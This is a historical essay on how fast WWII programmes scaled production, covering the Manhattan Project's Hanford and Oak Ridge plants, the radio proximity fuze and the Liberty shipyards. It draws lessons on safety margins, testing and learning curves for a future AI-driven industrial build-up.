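A Department of Energy fact sheet (2020) dates the start of construction to October 1943 and counts eleven months to fuel loading. That is a fair figure for how long the B Reactor took to build, but it understates the lead time, since the first plutonium came more than two years after the go-ahead. The plutonium was delivered about seventeen months after the August ground-breaking, close to the eighteen months a new aircraft assembly plant needed to produce its first acceptable plane. Concurrency let DuPont start up a process nobody had run at scale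 about as quickly as other firms started making aeroplanes, though few of those firms had as strong a claim on labour and materials.

There was no time to build a pilot version of the water-cooled design. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, DuPont's engineers had to turn the physicists' ideas into blueprints fast enough to keep ahead of the construction crews. They sometimes fell behind, and in the summer of 1943 DuPont was short of both workers and final drawings, so it stopped work on the chemical plants that would extract the plutonium and put everyone on the first reactor. At the end of the year the chemical plants were still just two enormous holes in the ground. The first two extraction buildings were ready in December 1944, just as the reactor had fuel to send them.

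DuPont saved time on purchasing by ordering steel as soon as it knew roughly what it needed and storing it until the builders were ready. It also split orders for similar items among several suppliers. In its history of the construction, the Manhattan District (1946), the army organisation in charge of the project, counted about 47,000 purchase orders from DuPont.

Hanford had trouble keeping workers. Recruiters interviewed about 262,000 people and hired 94,307, nearly twice the 50,000 who lived at Hanford when its population peaked in the summer of 1944. Many early arrivals left after finding tents, barracks and nothing to do in the evenings. Turnover fell in the second half of 1943 after the company raised pay and built recreation halls. By September the normal work week was six nine-hour days.

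### What the small reactor at Oak Ridge taught

DuPont insisted on one trial plant, a small air-cooled reactor at Oak Ridge called X-10, with a chemical plant beside it. Construction began in February 1943, and the reactor started a chain reaction nine months later, on 4 November. By then DuPont had been building at Hanford for more than two months, so the lessons of X-10 could affect only the parts of the larger plant that had not yet been built.

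X-10 was also cooled by air, so it could not test the water cooling used at Hanford. DuPont had chosen air when it still expected Hanford's reactors to use helium, another gas, and the Hanford design changed to water when work on X-10 was already under way. X-10 could run only at far lower power than the Hanford reactors.

The Oak Ridge pilot plant was still very useful. Its chemists practised handling intensely radioactive material by remote control and found that the chemical DuPont had chosen didn't suit one late stage of the extraction. A chemical DuPont had passed over worked well there, so Hanford switched to it for that stage. Discovering the problem at Hanford would have meant altering equipment behind thick concrete.

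Los Alamos received plutonium samples from X-10 in the spring of 1944, and measurements showed that reactor-made plutonium contained an impurity that ruled out the simpler of the laboratory's two bomb designs. Los Alamos dropped that design for plutonium on 17 July, two months before Hanford loaded fuel. All the plutonium Hanford would make now depended on the second design, which seemed unlikely to work. Without X-10, the laboratory would have learned of the impurity from Hanford's first deliveries in February 1945, at least six months later.

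### The reactor that stopped

The B Reactor started up just after midnight on 27 September 1944 and ran for about three hours at a higher power than any earlier reactor. Then the power began to fall, and by the evening of the 28th the reaction had stopped. The next morning the reaction restarted on its own, and the power climbed to its previous level before falling again.

The cause was a form of xenon, a gas that the reaction produces. Xenon absorbs neutrons, the particles that keep a chain reaction going, and as it built up, too few neutrons remained to sustain the reaction. After the reactor stopped, the xenon decayed, the reaction revived, and more xenon formed. Earlier reactors had run at too low a power for anyone to notice the effect.

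The scientists' design had 1,500 fuel channels, but DuPont had built the reactor with 2,004, which allowed more fuel and therefore more neutrons. In recollections published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, a DuPont employee named Babcock described warning the company's managers that the smaller reactor would probably fail to reach its planned power. DuPont made the change, and accepted the delay, when the shield blocks with the holes for the fuel were about to be shipped to Hanford. Some of the scientists had complained that DuPont was being too cautious.

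Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the reactor's extra channels. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room* credits the DuPont engineer George Graves, who insisted on a margin in case the scientists had missed something. Crawford Greenewalt, who coordinated DuPont's work with the scientists', said the extra channels saved the project. A letter in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* credits another DuPont man, Worthington, and describes a one-third margin as normal practice in chemical engineering at the time. If the letter is right, the margin came from routine practice, which planners can copy more easily than one engineer's insistence.

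The margin was barely enough. According to the same letter, the reactor settled at a steady output with about 1,950 channels in use, so compensating for xenon took about 450 of the 504 spare channels. A 25 percent margin would have provided 1,875 channels, probably too few.

DuPont also had to include the extra channels before the reactor first ran, because radioactivity would then make many of its parts impossible to reach and nobody could have drilled more channels through the shield. Without the extra channels, the other two Hanford reactors would presumably have had the same fault. A replacement that took as long to build as the first reactor would have been ready for fuel around the end of August 1945, after the war ended.

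Filling the extra channels with fuel got the reactor working. Operators removed the first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day 1944, and the reactor reached full power in February 1945, five months after fuel loading, according to the Hanford Site's *B Reactor*.

### Y-12: rust in the magnets

The uranium plants at Oak Ridge broke down in different ways, and their problems lasted longer than Hanford's. The project got its uranium by combining the plants, not through a single fix as at Hanford.

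Y-12 separated uranium with huge electromagnets, arranged in ovals that the staff called racetracks. On 14 January 1943 Groves told the astonished contractors to have the first racetrack working by 1 July. According to the site's own history pages, they began the first building on 18 February. The designers did not settle the plant's design until 17 March, when they also added a second stage of smaller racetracks. The contractors started on those before they had formal authorisation.

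Copper was so scarce that the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets for Y-12. There was no such substitute for electronic tubes, generators and regulators, and shortages of them delayed the plant. In July 1943 Los Alamos tripled its estimate of how much material a bomb would need, and Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12 before any of it had run. The town of Oak Ridge also outgrew its plans. The army first laid it out for about 13,000 residents, but 75,000 lived there in September 1945.

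The first racetrack began running in October 1943, about three months late. Vacuum tanks leaked, the magnets pulled them out of line, welds failed, and newly trained operators made mistakes. Worst of all, the magnet coils kept short-circuiting. According to Y-12's *Construction of Building 9201-1 (Alpha 1)*, after weeks with hardly a steady run, staff shut the racetrack down in early December, opened some of the coils, and found rust and sediment in the cooling oil. Groves visited on 15 December and sent the magnets back to the manufacturer, Allis-Chalmers, for repair.

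A pilot plant would very likely have caught the dirty oil, since small magnets can rust as easily as large ones. The second racetrack started in mid-January 1944 but ran only intermittently, and electrical faults appeared faster than the crews could fix them. The first four racetracks did not run together until April, four months behind schedule. The second stage opened in March and worked so badly that its designers had to rework it completely.

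But each racetrack at Y-12 could produce uranium on its own, so the plant could deliver small amounts while most of it was unfinished or broken. James Conant, a chemist and senior adviser to the project, had pointed out this advantage in December 1942. By the end of February 1944 the second racetrack alone had made enough to send samples to Los Alamos.

### K-25 and S-50

K-25, the other large uranium plant, used gaseous diffusion, which meant pumping uranium as a gas through a long series of porous barriers. Conant knew that the plant would yield nothing until it was in full operation. Contractors started preparing the ground for its power station in June 1943. In September, before anyone knew how to make the barriers, they began the main building, a half-mile-long U of fifty connected four-storey buildings.

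By January 1943 Edward Norris, an interior decorator, and Edward Adler, a chemist, had developed a promising nickel mesh barrier, and Groves ordered full-scale production. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Houdaille-Hershey, a company best known for car shock absorbers, began building a factory for it in Decatur on 1 April. By the autumn Kellex, the main contractor for K-25, had made another barrier that combined the mesh with a different method, and the project's leaders had to decide what to do with a factory designed for the older one.

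Neither barrier could yet be made in quantity to the standard needed. In late summer 1943 Groves had already cut the most troublesome part out of K-25 and limited the plant to supplying partly enriched uranium to Y-12. He then ordered a crash programme on barriers so that the building would not stand idle. By the middle of 1944 even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, had given up on it. The barriers did arrive, and the plant was going through its final leak tests in the winter of 1944–45. By March 1945 the operators had fixed most of its faults.

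The third plant, S-50, was an afterthought. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the navy, had developed a way to enrich uranium slightly using heat, but reviewers in 1942 and 1943 had judged it too slow to help much. In late April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wrote to Groves suggesting that the method be reconsidered. It needed a lot of steam, which K-25's nearly finished power station could supply while the rest of K-25 waited for barriers.

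Groves gave a Cleveland contractor ninety days to get the S-50 plant running. It was to be more than twenty times the size of the plant Abelson was building for the navy. The work took much longer than ninety days, but the finished sections were producing small amounts that winter, and the whole plant was complete by about March 1945, less than a year after Oppenheimer's letter. It was built this quickly largely because it repeated one simple unit and because a delay elsewhere had made a power station available.

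### From parallel routes to a single line

The project paid for several methods because nobody could tell which would work. If each of n methods has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each method independently had a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 75 per cent with two methods and 87.5 per cent with three. The real chances were less independent, because all the plants competed for the same skilled workers and equipment and shared the same few managers. Still, they failed for unrelated technical reasons, such as rust in Y-12's oil and problems with K-25's barriers.

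The formula also assumes that a method either works or fails, but at Oak Ridge each one worked only partly. In 1944 Groves concluded that no single plant would make enough uranium in time. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the district, worked out a schedule in which S-50 and K-25 did the early part of the enrichment and Y-12 finished it. Y-12's first-stage equipment had to be altered to take the partly enriched feed. By the spring of 1945 the plants together were supplying the uranium for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August. The planners in 1942 had thought of the methods as rivals, so they had not counted on the benefit of combining them.

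The cost figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* come from the Atomic Energy Commission's official history and cover building and running each site through the end of 1945. The table lists them with dates and staff numbers from the official histories.

| Plant | Construction | Start-up | People | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-10, trial reactor | 9 months, February to November 1943 | First plutonium within a month | | $27 million for the whole laboratory |
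| Hanford, B Reactor | 11 months, October 1943 to September 1944 | 5 months to full power | 50,000 residents at the whole site, summer 1944 | $390 million for the whole site |
| Y-12 | 8 months to the first racetrack, February to October 1943 | 6 months until four racetracks ran together | Almost 22,000 needed to run it, spring 1945 | $478 million |
| K-25 | About 16 months for the main building, from September 1943 | A few months, to March 1945 | 12,000 operators | $512 million |
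| S-50 | Complete by about March 1945 | Sections ran as they were finished | | $16 million |

The three uranium plants cost about $1 billion, more than half of the project's $1.9 billion. S-50 accounted for less than 2 per cent of the plants' cost. Y-12 went up faster than K-25 but spent more of its time in start-up, and the two reached useful output by nearly the same date. Fast construction postponed the problems until start-up, when thousands of operators were already on the payroll waiting for the machines to work.

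### Where a margin is no help

Hanford's spare channels make a strong case for margins, but they worked because the physicists had the right design and had only underestimated how much fuel it needed. A margin can't help when the design itself is wrong. Making the Decatur factory a third larger, for example, would only have produced a third more of a barrier that the project no longer wanted. The plutonium gun, a bomb design that Los Alamos abandoned in July 1944, also had a flaw that a margin couldn't fix. The laboratory recovered only because a few people had already been working on the alternative, at first with low priority.

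The synthetic rubber programme recovered in the same way because it had alcohol plants. A planner who builds before the research is finished therefore needs spare capacity in case the quantities are wrong and a second method in case the first is wrong in principle, and has to pay for both before knowing which kind of error will occur.

Some of that money will always look wasted afterwards. The project spent $27 million on plants for heavy water, which reactors can use in place of graphite, in case Hanford's graphite reactors failed. Hanford never needed it. The physicist Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's 1945 account of the project, admitted that building and researching at the same time had caused confusion and inefficiency. He thought most of the research done for Hanford between the end of 1942 and the end of 1944 would never be used for its original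 purpose, but he defended it because any of those unused results might have been the one that saved the plant.

Smyth's argument matters for an industrial explosion because abundant AI researchers would make that sort of insurance much cheaper. They could study thousands of possible failures before a plant opened, and some might calculate an effect like xenon's in advance. A person or machine would still have to open the equipment to find problems like the rust in the coils. Automated factories that only copied a working factory could avoid most of these risks, but each new process would bring them back. Hanford suggests that even when money is not a constraint, the first plant of its kind may take about half as long to reach full power as it took to build.

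## Holding quality while volume rises: the radio proximity fuze

A factory that makes a product by the million has to keep getting it right while it takes on new workers and suppliers, whereas the engineers at Hanford had to get one reactor working. The American radio proximity fuze of the Second World War is an unusually clear case, because its makers fired some of their fuzes from guns every day and counted how many worked.

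A fuze sets off the explosive in a shell. Early in the war, naval gunners firing at distant aircraft used a clockwork fuze, which they set for the time the shell should take to reach the plane. A slight error made the shell burst too far away to damage the plane. A proximity fuze carries a tiny radio that transmits as the shell flies and picks up the waves the plane reflects. Within about 70 feet of the plane, the returning signal is strong enough to trip a switch and fire the detonator.

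*VT Fuzes*, a chapter of the official history of the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance (Rowland and Boyd, 1953), describes a radio with five vacuum tubes, the fragile glass parts that did the work transistors did later. With its battery and safety devices, the radio had to fit into the space of a pint milk bottle, survive a shock 20,000 times the force of gravity, and then spin almost 500 times a second.

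### From a request to 70,000 a day

The Bureau of Ordnance, which bought the navy's weapons, asked government scientists for a proximity fuze in August 1940. A group under the physicist Merle Tuve got the job and in 1942 became the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) of Johns Hopkins University. The Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*, a collection of reports from 1945 and 1946, records that British scientists had promising fuzes for bombs and rockets but thought nobody could make one for guns during the war.

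| Date | Months from request | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | 13 | A complete fuze worked at the end of its flight |
| January 1942 | 17 | 52 per cent of a test group worked |
| September 1942 | 25 | Factory delivered its first accepted fuzes |
| October 1942 | 26 | 500 a day |
| January 1943 | 29 | The cruiser Helena shot down a Japanese bomber |
| December 1944 | 52 | More than 40,000 a day |
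| Summer 1945 | About 59 | About 70,000 a day |

The lead time to the first accepted fuzes was 25 months, most of it research. Jennings, in *Crosley's Secret War Effort*, dates the navy's letter of intent to the Crosley Corporation, the first manufacturer, to November 1941, only ten months before the first fuzes were accepted. The Bureau had committed more than $50 million before anyone fired a fuze at a real target. In August 1942 the cruiser Cleveland tried the fuze against three radio-controlled planes. Howeth, who was serving aboard, reports in *The Proximity Fuze* (1963) that four bursts destroyed them all. This was good evidence that the bursts could destroy a plane, but there were far too few shots to measure reliability.

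Daily output started from a tiny base and doubled about every four months between October 1942 and the end of 1944, then grew more slowly. In its own history of the project, APL counts about 1.3 million fuzes by the end of 1943, 8.3 million in 1944 and 22,073,481 in all by 14 August 1945, which leaves about 12.5 million for the last seven and a half months. Rowland and Boyd put the total at the end of 1943 at almost 2 million, so the annual multiplier for 1944 was between four and six and a half.

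The price of a fuze fell from $732 in the experimental stage to $18 in 1945. The navy's yearly contracts rose from $60 million in 1942 to $450 million in 1945 and totaled just over $1 billion, or about $46 a fuze. The $18 price therefore applies only to late production and presumably excludes much of the spending on plants and development.

By the end of 1944, 87 companies were working at 110 plants under contract to the Bureau. Five of them did the final assembly, supplied by more than 2,000 others. *Radio Proximity Fuzes*, a history from the US standards agency NIST, repeats an estimate that the fuzes took about 25 per cent of the country's electronics manufacturing capacity and 75 per cent of its plastics moulding capacity, but gives no basis for it. The figures for tubes are firmer. By the end of the war, Sylvania was delivering nearly half a million fuze tubes a day, compared with 600,000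 tubes a day from the entire industry in peacetime.

### Making a tube that could survive a gun

Tuve's group began with the small tubes sold for hearing aids, which proved surprisingly strong when dropped on concrete and armour plate. Porter, who worked in the group, remembers in *Recollections on the Development of Radio-Controlled Proximity Fuzes* that tubes became tougher as they became smaller. To find out what broke, the group fired parts straight up from a homemade gun in a farm field and dug them out with posthole diggers. An engineer named Mindlin, who had just investigated the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, worked out how much force the wire structures inside a tube could stand. The makers strengthened those structures and packed the tubes in wax to protect the glass.

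Designing a tube that a factory could make quickly was harder than designing one that survived firing. In a letter of September 1944, which APL quotes, Tuve reviewed the five companies that had started making rugged tubes. All five had designs that survived firing. One company never got beyond laboratory quantities, despite two years of spending on pilot lines. Another peaked at 4,000 a day, and a third at 20,000 because its design did not suit fast production. A fourth made two million tubes, enough for 400,000 fuzes, but they varied so much that the programme set them aside and stopped production early in 1943. The fifth, Sylvania, was making 260,000 a day.

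According to Porter, Sylvania's Roger Wise had insisted from the start that it must be possible to make the tube in enormous quantities. Five designs worked in 1942, but they provided far fewer than five sources of supply. Paying all five companies was still sensible, for the same reason as paying for several uranium processes at Oak Ridge.

### How tube survival limited output

A fuze works only if every essential part works. If a fuze has n such parts, and each survives with probability p independently of the others, the share of fuzes that work is

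Y = p^n

| Share of tubes that survive | Share of fuzes with all five tubes working |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 98% | 90% |

Improving tube survival from 90 to 98 per cent gives about 50 per cent more working fuzes from the same factories and workers. To get the same gain without better tubes, the programme would have had to build 50 per cent more plants and find parts for them.

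The formula can be rearranged to estimate how often each part survives, as p = Y^(1/n). In the test of January 1942, 52 per cent of the fuzes worked. If tubes had caused every failure, about 88 per cent of them must have survived. A few months later, 70 per cent of fuzes from the factory worked, which implies 93 per cent tube survival on the same assumption. Batteries, switches and soldered joints failed too, so the tubes were probably better than these figures suggest. Every extra part makes the target harder to reach. With fifteen essential parts that each survive 98 per cent of the time, only 74 per cent of fuzes would work.

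The navy made the job easier by accepting fuzes that worked half the time, a standard that Rowland and Boyd call ridiculously low for ordnance. This was a good decision because the clockwork fuze was so poor. In 1943 a quarter of the five-inch shells the navy fired at aircraft had proximity fuzes, and they got credit for 51 per cent of the kills, which made each one about three times as effective as the others. Gunners may have saved the new fuzes for easier targets, but this could hardly explain the whole difference.

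APL's safety standard allowed no more than one burst near the gun's muzzle in a million rounds. Nobody could verify this by firing samples, because being 95 per cent sure would take about three million rounds without a burst. The designers instead built in several safety devices, which inspectors tested separately. For one of these, a mercury switch, inspectors spun samples to time how quickly the switch armed the fuze, then handled the samples roughly and X-rayed them.

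### Firing a sample from every lot

Lot acceptance testing is a way of judging products that an inspector can't test without destroying them. A lot is a group of units made at about the same time from the same parts. Testers use up a random sample and accept or reject the whole lot on the result. (Regulators release vaccines by the batch on a similar principle.)

In October 1942 the navy flew a tenth of each day's fuzes from a depot in California to its proving ground in Virginia for testing. The fraction could fall later because the precision of a sample depends mostly on the number fired and hardly at all on the size of the lot. At the peak, APL often fired and recovered more than 600 test shells a day, including experimental ones. That was about 1 per cent of the 70,000 fuzes a day that the factories made in 1945.

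Porter says that APL fired groups of 20 to 100 when it wanted statistical information. Suppose the rule was to accept a lot if at least half of the sample worked. The table gives the chance that a lot would pass.

| True share of working fuzes in the lot | Chance of passing if 20 are fired | Chance of passing if 100 are fired |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24% | 3% |
| 50% | 59% | 54% |
| 60% | 87% | 98% |

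Testing 20 fuzes from each lot would let through almost a quarter of the lots in which only 40 per cent of fuzes worked. Testing 100 would reject nearly all of those lots but would use 80 more fuzes per lot.

Rejecting lots improves quality only if some lots are worse than others. If every fuze had the same independent chance of failing, the rejected fuzes would be as good as the accepted ones. In practice quality did vary. Porter recalls runs of failures after changes on the production line, such as brittle glass in the tubes, or larger welding tabs introduced to make the filaments easier to see. Such faults affect many tubes at once, so testing a modest sample is likely to reveal them.

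Testing helped increase output by showing engineers what the factory needed to change. APL's engineers took apart the recovered fuzes and telephoned instructions to Crosley, which adjusted its line and built a new lot the next day. The lot then went by rail to Washington, where staff put the fuzes into test shells and fired them. The cycle took two days.

Many firms had to build to the same specification while the design kept changing. The Bureau lacked the facilities to control quality, so it gave the job to Tuve's group, whose staff grew from 100 in 1942 to 700 in 1944. Company engineers ran the assembly lines, and the Bureau approved design changes. The arrangement caused friction between APL's supervisors and company engineers. Some plants kept a pilot line beside the main one to try out changes, which Ford could not easily have done with a bomber. According to Defense Media Network,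 several plants closed because APL's inspections found poor components.

Allard, in *The Development of the Radio Proximity Fuze*, attributes much of the fuze's success to one body being responsible for everything from research to quality control. Allard contrasts this with wartime Germany, where rival groups often divided technical projects among themselves. German work on proximity fuzes began in the early 1930s and was still unfinished when the war in Europe ended. The explanation is plausible, but Germany differed from the United States in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

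### How long each fault took to fix

The Naval Historical Center's reports describe the main faults in enough detail to date most of the fixes.

| Fault | How it appeared | Fix | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical noise, partly from the tubes, made shells burst early | Firing trials in September 1941 | A tube with one filament in place of two, and other changes | About 4 months to pass 50 per cent |
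| Softening wax, weak tube supports and unreliable safety switches in the fuze for British ships | Poor fuzes from the first production | An emergency programme from May 1943 | About 4 months |
| Dry batteries deteriorated in the tropics | Fuzes in storage with the fleet from late 1942 | A battery that stays inactive until the gun fires | About 18 months |
| Waves set off fuzes fired low over the sea | Attacks by torpedo planes | An extra circuit | Delivered in May 1944, 16 months after first combat |
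| Solder in the nose melted from air friction | Early bursts in 1943, and again in August 1944 | A wax coating, then a new design without the joint | More than a year, including the recurrence |
| Damp ruined electrical parts | Fuzes in tropical storage | None by the end of the war | Unsolved |

Faults that showed up as soon as someone fired the fuze took months to fix at most, and some of those on the production line probably took days. Faults that depended on storage or conditions at sea took more than a year. The battery is the clearest example. Dry batteries could fail after three months in the South Pacific. The National Carbon Company had a replacement ready for experiments in February 1942, before the first fuzes reached the fleet, but fuzes with the new battery were not ready for the fleet's five-inch guns until about May 1944.

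A quick test could miss a fault if it did not match conditions in the gun. Inspectors had been spinning the safety switches for the British fuze faster than a British gun did, so they missed a fault that appeared only at lower speeds. The solder problem came back because a wax coating had fixed it in 1943 before the engineers fully understood the cause, and they could not use wax on the new navy fuze they introduced in 1944.

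Around the end of the war, 70 to 80 per cent of new fuzes worked, compared with 70 per cent of new factory-made fuzes in 1942. Output had risen about 140-fold while quality stayed level or improved slightly, even though the later fuzes were smaller. Damp would have made fuzes less reliable as they aged.

### Which products can improve this way

The fuze suited rapid testing. Destroying a hundred in tests cost $1,800 at the 1945 price. Each fuze had to work only once, for a few seconds, so a single shot tested almost all of its working life. The armed forces eventually needed thirty models, but most of the later ones shared one basic design, so engineers could often apply the same fix to several.

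Bombers, ships and reactors lack these advantages. Ford could not have destroyed a hundred B-24s a week to find a weak part, and builders of welded ships often learned about hull cracks only after delivery. Makers of smaller durable parts, such as motors and bearings, can run samples until they fail, but a fault that appears after 10,000 hours of use takes more than a year to find unless the test speeds up the wear.

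Unlike the fuze, complex durable products can be repaired before delivery. If a robot had thirty motorised joints and 98 per cent of joints were good, only 55 per cent of robots would have thirty good joints. But the maker could test each joint before assembly and replace any bad ones, so low yield would require extra joints and labour but would not by itself leave nearly half the robots useless.

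## Raising output through repetition: the Liberty shipyards

A shipyard that builds the same ship repeatedly gets quicker at it. The American Liberty ship programme used this kind of repetition on the largest scale, and economists have argued for decades about how much of its speed came from practice.

By 1940 German submarines were sinking so many freighters that Britain was using more supplies than it received. That September a small group of British shipbuilders came to the United States with plans for a freighter and permission to order sixty (*The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade*, Invention & Technology). The US Maritime Commission, which ran the government's merchant shipbuilding, adapted the British design in 1941 for a far larger programme of its own. The resulting Liberty ship was slow and plain, and it had an old-fashioned steam engine because the navy needed the modern turbines.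 Sixteen yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships over four years (Thompson 1999, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*).

Older yards assembled each hull piece by piece on the ways, the sloping berths used for launching. Each ship occupied a berth for months, so the number of berths limited output. The Liberty yards built much of each ship elsewhere, in large sections that cranes lifted onto the ways. They also welded the hulls, because welding was quicker than riveting and easier to teach. Crews could turn a section over in the workshop so that welders worked facing down, the easiest position for a beginner.

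The shipyard at Richmond, California, finished some ships before the yard itself was complete. This overlap was much less risky than the one at Hanford, because British yards had already built very similar ships.

### The five-day ship

The first Liberty ship, the Patrick Henry, took 244 days from keel laying to delivery at the end of 1941. Thompson reports that early ships took about six months and later ones about thirty days. Other accounts give an average of 42 days for later ships, presumably a different set.

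The time a hull spends on the ways matters because it sets how often a yard can launch. If a yard has W ways and each hull occupies one for D days, then

ships launched per day = W / D

A yard with twelve slipways launches a ship every ten days if each hull spends 120 days on its slipway, and every two and a half days if each spends thirty.

Construction time fell by about five-sixths, while the labour used per ship fell by 55 per cent between December 1941 and December 1944. Time fell further than labour because the yards put more people on each ship at once and did more of the work before the keel was laid, when construction time began to be counted.

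In November 1942 one of the Richmond yards launched the Robert E. Peary four days and fifteen and a half hours after laying its keel. The yard was trying to beat the ten days that a Kaiser yard in Oregon had taken in September. Tassava's *Launching a Thousand Ships* describes how Kaiser and Bechtel, which ran the big western yards, sponsored production competitions to make use of their workers' patriotism.

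The record is a poor guide to how fast yards could build ships. The yard had prepared unusually large sections in advance and brought in extra workers, and the recorded time excludes both the preparation and the fitting-out after launch. A yard with all twelve ways working at that pace would have launched more than two and a half ships a day and needed steel, engines and finished sections at over six times the usual rate. No yard ever matched the record. It is still useful as a rough lower bound on final assembly time when everything the workers need is ready.

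### The learning curve

A learning curve describes how the labour needed for each unit falls as a factory's cumulative output grows. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, explains the usual rule with aircraft. The eighth plane takes 80 per cent as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth takes 80 per cent as much as the fiftieth. As a formula,

L(n) = L(1) × n^(−b), with b = −log₂(1 − r)

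where L(n) is the labour in the nth unit and r is the fall with each doubling of cumulative output. If r is 20 per cent, b is about 0.32.

| Unit | Doublings since the first | Labour compared with the first unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 100% |
| 2nd | 1 | 80% |
| 8th | 3 | 51% |
| 128th | 7 | 21% |
| 1,024th | 10 | 11% |

The labour needed per unit halves by the eighth unit, but does not halve again until about the 75th. Production of a new product therefore improves very quickly at first, and extrapolating from those early months greatly overestimates later gains. Hirschmann also warns that learning curves start at very different levels, so a planner cannot work out the cost of the first unit from the slope alone.

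The learning curve relates labour per ship to the number of ships built, but forecasters usually want to know how output changes over time. Suppose a yard keeps the same number of workers, and the labour needed per ship falls by 20 per cent each time the total number of ships built doubles. Its monthly output then grows roughly as the 0.47th power of the time it has been running, so growth from practice alone keeps slowing. After four times as long, the yard makes less than twice as many ships a month.

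To keep doubling its output every year, a yard needs more people or machines in addition to learning. Its cumulative output also doubles every year, so labour per ship falls by 20 per cent and the total labour it needs rises by 60 per cent a year (2 × 0.8 = 1.6) instead of doubling.

### How much of the gain was practice

In a 1965 paper, the economist Rapping reports that the labour hours needed to build a Liberty ship fell by 55 per cent between December 1941 and December 1944. Output per hour therefore rose by 122 per cent, which Rapping describes as about 40 per cent a year, although the compound rate is closer to 30 per cent. Even in the 1920s, a period of rapid improvement, output per hour in American manufacturing grew by only 5.6 per cent a year.

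Rapping thought learning explained much of this, because conditions in the yards were ideal for it. The design was new to the yards, most workers had never built a ship, and the managers had succeeded in other industries but were also new to shipbuilding.

The national figures show far less improvement than the textbook 20 per cent learning curve would predict from each yard's first ship. That curve reaches 45 per cent of its starting level after about three and a half doublings, a twelvefold increase in experience. The average Liberty yard built about 169 ships, more than seven doublings from its first, which would have brought the curve down to 19 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the yards started at different times and the monthly average mixes new yards with experienced ones.

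The yards also kept adding cranes, workshops and welding equipment as they gained experience, so a calculation that leaves out the equipment overstates the effect of practice. Suppose labour per ship halves, and the new cranes alone would have cut it by 30 per cent. Practice then accounts for a fall of only about 29 per cent, from 70 to 50 per cent of the original labour.

Thompson (2001) tested this with investment records from the National Archives. Including equipment noticeably changed the estimated rate of learning, and part of the measured productivity gain came at the expense of the ships' quality. In a 1997 draft of the study, Thompson had gone further, arguing that added equipment, lower quality and other factors explained virtually all of the improvement at Calship, one of the largest yards. The published version is safer to rely on, and it is consistent with a good deal of learning.

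Yards also learned from one another. Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, found that this was a significant source of productivity growth in wartime shipbuilding and may have mattered more than each yard's own practice. The benefit one yard got from another's experience was small, but there were many yards to learn from. If a yard gained only a tenth as much from a ship built elsewhere as from one it built itself, fifteen other yards building at the same pace would together have given it one and a half times the gain from its own ships.

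This result is more hopeful than the one for bomber plants, where on average about a third of what the first factory had learned did not carry over to a second. The Liberty yards had an easier job because they built one simple ship from the same drawings for a single customer, who could pass good ideas from yard to yard.

Earlier research had suggested that the yards also quickly lost what they had learned, which would have been unsurprising given how many workers left. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the archives, accounted for changes in the mix of ships, and found much less forgetting than others had reported, possibly none. The most likely explanation is that most of what the yards learned was built into their layout, equipment and division of work, which remained when workers quit.

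The Liberty yards' approach did not suit other ships. *Fighting Ships that Require Knowledge and Experience* (2014) points out that highly experienced builders made many of the navy's combat ships, using design skills and facilities that had taken years to develop. A programme that needs destroyers can't assume that new builders will improve as the Liberty yards did.

### The cracked hulls

Thompson measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop serious fractures. In January 1943 the welded tanker Schenectady, just built by a Kaiser yard, broke almost in two at its dock in Portland, Oregon, in calm water. Nearly a thousand of the roughly 4,700 welded merchant ships considered by an official board of investigation had suffered fractures, though only a few were lost.

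Poor welding was partly to blame for the cracks in Liberty ships, but many started in sound metal. The steel of the time turned brittle in cold water, and stress concentrated at sharp corners, especially those of the cargo hatches. On a riveted ship, a crack usually stopped at the edge of a plate, but a welded hull was effectively one piece of steel, so a crack could run across the deck and down the sides. This is a common danger when ramp-ups change the process to save labour, because the old method may have given protection that nobody had listed as a requirement.

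Engineers rounded and reinforced the hatch corners and riveted steel straps along the hull to stop any crack that started. The yards built these changes into new ships and altered many already in service. Fractures became much rarer. Steelmakers dealt with the brittleness of the steel only later, when shipping authorities began to set standards for its toughness at low temperatures.

The cracks took a long time to find, like the fuze faults that depended on conditions at sea. A ship with a small risk of cracking was still well worth having while submarines were sinking freighters, so speed was probably the right priority. But a productivity figure that counts cracked and sound ships equally is too high.

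### Beginners and the people who managed them

The yards and aircraft plants could use beginners only because they had simplified the jobs. According to *The Production Record*, in the official Army Air Forces history, the industry probably couldn't have taught a pre-war aircraft worker's range of skills to as many people as it needed in time, if at all.

The government's Training Within Industry programme gave supervisors courses, typically of about ten hours, in breaking a job into steps and teaching it to newcomers. Both industries also hired many women and Black workers whom they had previously turned away, and moved work to places with more available labour. The share of the main aircraft plants' workforce located away from the two coasts rose from 6 per cent in June 1942 to almost half two years later.

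Plants had to hire far more people than they needed because so many left. Willow Run was an extreme case, but in 1942 aircraft firms had to hire 2,100 workers for every 1,000 they added to their staff. Even between December 1944 and May 1945, when the main airframe firms were cutting 89,400 jobs, they hired 200,000 people. If every recruit needs a month's training, a firm in a boom like this would have to provide about two months of training for each worker it adds.

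Simplifying jobs increased the need for skilled people in one respect, because someone had to set up the tools and supervise the beginners. The army persuaded the draft authorities to leave many technicians in their jobs. In 1943 it also released men from active service to work at an engine plant in New Jersey for six months, a term later extended to twelve.

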